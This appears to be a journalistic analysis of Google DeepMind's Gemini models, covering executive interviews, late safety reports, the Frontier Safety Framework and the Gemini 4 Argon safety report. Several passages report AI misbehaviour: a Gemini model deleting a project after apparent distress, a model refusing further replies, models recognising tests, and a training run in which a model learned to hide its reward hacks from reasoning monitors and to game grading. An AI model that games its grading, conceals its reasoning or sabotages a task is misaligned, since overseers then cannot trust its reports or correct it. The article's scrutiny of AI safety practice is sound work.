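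That word describes what Gemini should do for people but not what Gemini is. Doshi didn't directly address whether Gemini should push back on users, although a collaborator who never disagrees isn't very useful. She told Sullivan that the persona will evolve with feedback about what users "resonate with," which could make Gemini more flattering, since people often resonate with praise. The sycophancy tests are presumably meant to catch this, which is another reason to publish their results.

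Labenz then asked whether Doshi worried about Gemini's psychology. Andon Labs had put Gemini in charge of a café in Sweden, and people who run such experiments report "doom loops" in which the model becomes discouraged and very hard on itself. Labenz asked whether she cared about reducing this distress from one generation to the next. Doshi said she hadn't thought about the phrase "psychological distress," but that it matters how Gemini communicates with its users, and then discussed the checkpoint tests. Kilpatrick called such episodes "a model bug" and asked users to report them.

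Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) documented this behavior in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models from seven families tasks such as impossible number puzzles, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Google's Gemini models and its open Gemma models produced far more distressed language than the others. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a high level of frustration, compared with under 1% for every non-Google model. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologized for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle," and in another case a Flash model said it would stop responding to messages saying it was wrong.

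All three researchers had ties to Anthropic, a competitor, and they used its model, Claude, as the judge. But a second judge from OpenAI mostly agreed with Claude, and the gap is far too large to be explained by the scoring method. The gap also matters to users whatever its cause. The researchers cite reports that Gemini deleted a project after an apparent crisis of self-worth.

Doshi and Kilpatrick are right that this is a product problem, but their answers would be just as good if Gemini felt nothing, so they don't resolve the question of model welfare. Doshi didn't say whether she thinks Gemini could have experiences that matter morally, or whether anyone at Google DeepMind is trying to find out. Tests of how a model communicates can't settle whether it has such experiences, because they only measure its text. Soligo and colleagues say their behavioral evidence can't distinguish inner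 states from role play or from patterns learned from human writing.

They also warn against treating distress purely as a matter of communication. With only 280 training examples, they cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Internal signs of negative emotion fell too, but they couldn't examine Gemini in the same way, and they caution that similar training in a more capable model might remove the expression of distress without removing its cause. Google could then see a better score on its looping test without learning whether the underlying problem had gone away.

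Labenz also asked whether Google DeepMind interviews its models about their welfare, such as how they feel about their deployment. Only Kilpatrick replied, arguing that a model has no information about how Google trains or serves it, so its answers are just "pontificating" based on its training data. This is a good objection to taking such interviews at face value, but it isn't a reason to ignore the subject. A researcher could partly address the objection by giving the model the missing facts, which Kilpatrick said might be interesting to try. Neither guest said whether Google DeepMind conducts such interviews.

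### Using Gemini to improve Gemini

Doshi was much more definite about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. She told Cognitive Revolution that Google already uses Gemini "pretty deeply" to improve Gemini. The simplest use is making employees more productive, but she also described Gemini submitting code changes that run evals and suggesting research ideas that lead to a better model. Labenz had asked for milestones or a date for handing research over to AI, but she gave neither.

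Her example was Dragan's ablations by phone, which took about an hour, including a report. Doshi said this kind of collaboration frees researchers to interpret results and decide what to do next. Kilpatrick was more cautious. He said the tools keep "the human in the driver's seat," and that letting an AI start large training runs wasn't realistic in the short to medium term, because a mistake would waste so much money and computing power.

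Kilpatrick's argument is about cost. It would weaken if training became cheaper or the AI's judgment improved, and it has little bearing on smaller experiments like Dragan's, which already need much less human effort. Neither of them raised the safety problem of using Gemini to test itself. Dragan was using these tools to look for problems in Gemini, and if Gemini helps run and summarize tests of its own behavior, it may overlook in its report the same faults it shows in conversation. Keough had a similar problem with a Gemini judge and used another company's model as a check. Doshi didn't say whether Google does the same.

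She also discussed self-improvement almost entirely as an opportunity. In her two interviews from May 2026, she didn't talk about AI helping someone to make biological or chemical weapons, models deceiving their developers, or people losing control of AI, partly because neither Sullivan nor Labenz asked her directly about any of these. She has talked about cybersecurity, the misuse of highly capable models, and the Frontier Safety Framework, under which Google tests for severe risks, according to TWiT's *Google’s Multi-Layered Approach to AI Safety*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of another podcast appearance. But that summary doesn't mention the other three topics either.

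## Release stages and safety reports

Google labels a new Gemini model experimental, preview or stable, depending on how finished it is. In June 2025 a host of the Stack Overflow podcast asked whether Gemini 2.5 was still experimental, and Doshi replied that Pro and Flash were both in preview. Developers could already pay for them, build on them and "scale them up," she said, but Google was still testing them and expected to release new versions soon. It would then settle on a version that would stay available longer.

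Doshi said Google releases models early to get feedback for a later, more stable version. Users also get the new model months sooner.

The main risk for them is that the model changes. Kilpatrick made this point on the podcast, saying that some developers work in industries where a model has to stay the same and that the 2.5 models weren't ready for them. Suppose an insurer tries a preview on 500 old claims, finds that it sorts them correctly and puts it to work. Google then replaces it with a version that is better on average but misreads one kind of claim. The insurer can no longer rely much on its test, and it may not notice the problem for weeks. Safety can also change, as it did between the preview and stable versions of 2.5 Flash.

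Google has also changed a label after release. When it updated the model card for 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it renamed the March version from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" and called the new version "Preview (05-06)." It was reasonable to want to tell the two apart, but people had been using the March version for six weeks when Google moved it to a category for less finished models.

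### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." Within days, the AI policy newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. It argued that without a model card, outsiders couldn't know whether Google had done any safety tests.

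Google signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in Fortune's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. It promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope," as quoted by Transformer, which meant models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

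At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also agreed to publicly report the capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models or systems. The commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. But companies promised to explain how, "if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks.

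A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming." The report had still not appeared a week later. The spokesperson didn't answer when Fortune asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

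Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies unable to keep even their own voluntary promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly." Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the industry with makers of cars and planes, who could never sell a product first and investigate its safety later. Her comparison fits an untested model, but Google said it had tested this one. A closer parallel would be a carmaker that crash-tests a car, starts selling it and publishes the results some weeks later. Until Google publishes its results, early users have to take its word for them, which the White House commitments were supposed to prevent.

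The six-page card came out about three weeks after the launch. Bankston, still dissatisfied, called it "meager" in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency." He complained that it left out key results, such as how the model did when testers tried to trick it into giving instructions for bioweapons. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing or had decided to hold back the results until every user had the model. If Google's April 2 statement was true, the second explanation is more likely.

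Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate." It said a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version was fully available, and that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family."

Google published its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June, nearly three months after the launch. The company wrote that the new models kept "robust" safety metrics while becoming much more helpful. It also found that 2.5 Pro was below the company's critical levels for severe risks but had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google was testing newer versions by then, so the March version may not have crossed that threshold. If it did, Google should have told the public sooner.

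The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported by July. It found a "moderate level of detail" on biological and chemical risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated the detail "high" for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations, and found that DeepSeek had reported nothing for R1. So Google's reporting on these risks was respectable, and its lateness was the bigger failing.

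### When the duty to report begins

Google's defense depends on whether a public report is due when people can use a model or when the company considers it finished. The White House wording refers to "public releases" and doesn't mention finished versions. Doshi's description of a preview also sounds a lot like a public release, since anyone can pay for the model and build a product on it. By mid-April Google was making 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students. A person who wanted help with a weapon could have used the preview as easily as the stable version.

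Google has two decent arguments. Neither set of commitments, as quoted by Google's critics, gives a deadline, so a report three weeks late doesn't break a written rule. And a report on a model that is about to change will soon be out of date. But Google can update a model card whenever it likes, and did so for this model in May. Reporting "once per model family" is also very hard to reconcile with a promise to report on "all" significant releases.

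If the duty to publish a model card started only with the finished version, it would never have applied to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google never finished that model. Google DeepMind lists no model card for it and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only." Artificial Analysis was still calling the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview at the end of September 2026, seven months after Google published its card. If Google had waited for a stable version, people would have used its largest model all that time without a card.

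The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the 2.5 Pro release also broke the Seoul commitments. This is a harder case to make, because those commitments give companies more room to keep information private. Still, it is difficult to see what risk or trade secret prevented Google from telling Fortune whether a government institute had tested the model.

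Bankston also worried about "once per model family" because a company can fine-tune a model for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity, and the result may behave very differently from the original. Google has since released such a model, 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's list has a card for 3.8 Flash but none under the Cyber name, although one card can cover two models, as the one for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Image does.

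### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google tests its models for the most dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it describes as a set of protocols for severe risks. The framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels," thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds enough protection. One level concerns "uplift," or how much a model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that may be approaching a critical level.

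Deciding whether a model has reached an alert threshold can take considerable judgment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card published that August, reports that experts tried to get the model's help in two weapons scenarios. Overall, the model helped them modestly more than the web did. But some experts got accurate, usable information for every step of both scenarios, so Google decided that the model had reached the threshold.

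It nevertheless placed the model below the critical level, for two reasons. The first was that the experts' average results were modest, which isn't very reassuring because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The second was that the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. This is a better reason, since people who know enough to steer the model need its help least.

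Google also reported that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the critical level, and stayed below the alert threshold for manipulating people. It found the model "observant enough" to recognize when it was in a test, though the model couldn't get around the test's restrictions. This makes every other result a little less certain, because a model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it.

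Google left the evidence for these verdicts to a separate framework report, which it said in the card it would publish "shortly." The card also refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card in nine places. That makes sense for the hardware, since Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash. But two of the references are for the safety policies and evaluation method, and the safety scores are hard to understand without them.

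How soon "shortly" is matters more now than it did in 2025. The 3.7 Flash model card is dated August 13, and Google announced 3.8 Flash 20 days later, on September 2. If the framework report were as late as the 2.5 Pro card, it would appear after Google had replaced the model.

In Google's favor, 3.7 Flash probably wasn't covered by the White House commitments, but Google published its severe-risk results anyway. According to its model card, it scored one point below two competitors on Artificial Analysis' index, and those weren't the strongest models available either.

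### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's timing improved soon after the dispute. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, 2025, the day subscribers got that mode. The Gemini 3 Pro card was also dated the day of the model's release, in November, even though the model was a preview. Google said in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was giving more information than in earlier cards, including on training data and intended uses.

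Google also wrote a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. To work out how someone might misuse the model to make a weapon, it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment. It admitted that its estimates of the resulting harm were "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

Google was more careful with the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. It gave safety testers access first and made subscribers wait for some weeks. This shows that a company can get feedback on an unfinished model without releasing it to the public, although a few testers will find fewer everyday problems than millions of users would.

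In its launch post for Gemini 3, Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode and said that the UK AI Security Institute had early access, so a commenter on thezvi was partly unfair to complain that Google hadn't named its outside testers. But a list of names doesn't show who tested what or who found which problem. The commenter suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their full reports later. This would take Google little effort, and readers would no longer have to rely on its summary of the testers' findings.

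| Model | Public release | First safety document | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card, about three weeks later | Technical report, June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Card, same day | Framework report, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Card, August 13, with severe-risk results | Framework report promised "shortly" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Card, same day | Safety and security report, October 2026 |

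Argon's release date is debatable. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that trusted security teams were getting it first. But according to 凤凰网's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), Google confirmed that Argon had been on LMArena since September 15 under the name "3.8 Flash."

If so, the public could chat with Argon four weeks before they could read about its safety, a longer gap than for 2.5 Pro. Argon's case is less serious, because visitors to LMArena couldn't build a product on the model and most of them didn't know what it was. A strict company could still publish a page of basic safety results before putting a model on a public test site.

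### What Google disclosed about Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, at least 15 times the length of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with a section on independent testing for each of the first three, each only about a page long. Google also looked at whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests.

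The report partly answers a question Doshi left open in May, when Labenz asked her for milestones on the way to AI doing AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Some of the work is becoming automated, but people are still involved.

The most interesting disclosure is about a mistake in training. Models can learn to "reward hack," or get a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. A model asked to write a program, for example, might look up the expected answers and copy them in. Developers can sometimes catch this because the model writes out its reasoning first and mentions the trick there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), by the heads of safety and security, describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

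During training, the model became less likely to mention its hacks, according to figures from the full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If those signs are a fair measure of how often it hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

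In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the faulty run, though it comes from only two runs. Google said the faulty run was small and "not part of any production model," so this is not a defect in Argon. Dragan and Popa used the faulty run to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

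Nobody outside Google could have discovered this mistake, and the company had no obvious commercial reason to disclose it. The disclosure is useful to other developers, who could easily make the same mistake and take the cleaner reasoning as a sign of progress. Dragan and Popa also included some less flattering results about Argon itself. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

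Even a long report published on release day can miss things. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful for catching bad behavior. In October 2026 it still scored higher on this ability than all the newer models. Google couldn't have included the result in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that February because the benchmark didn't exist yet. But Google says in its model cards that it may update them with new evaluations, and this would be a good one to add.
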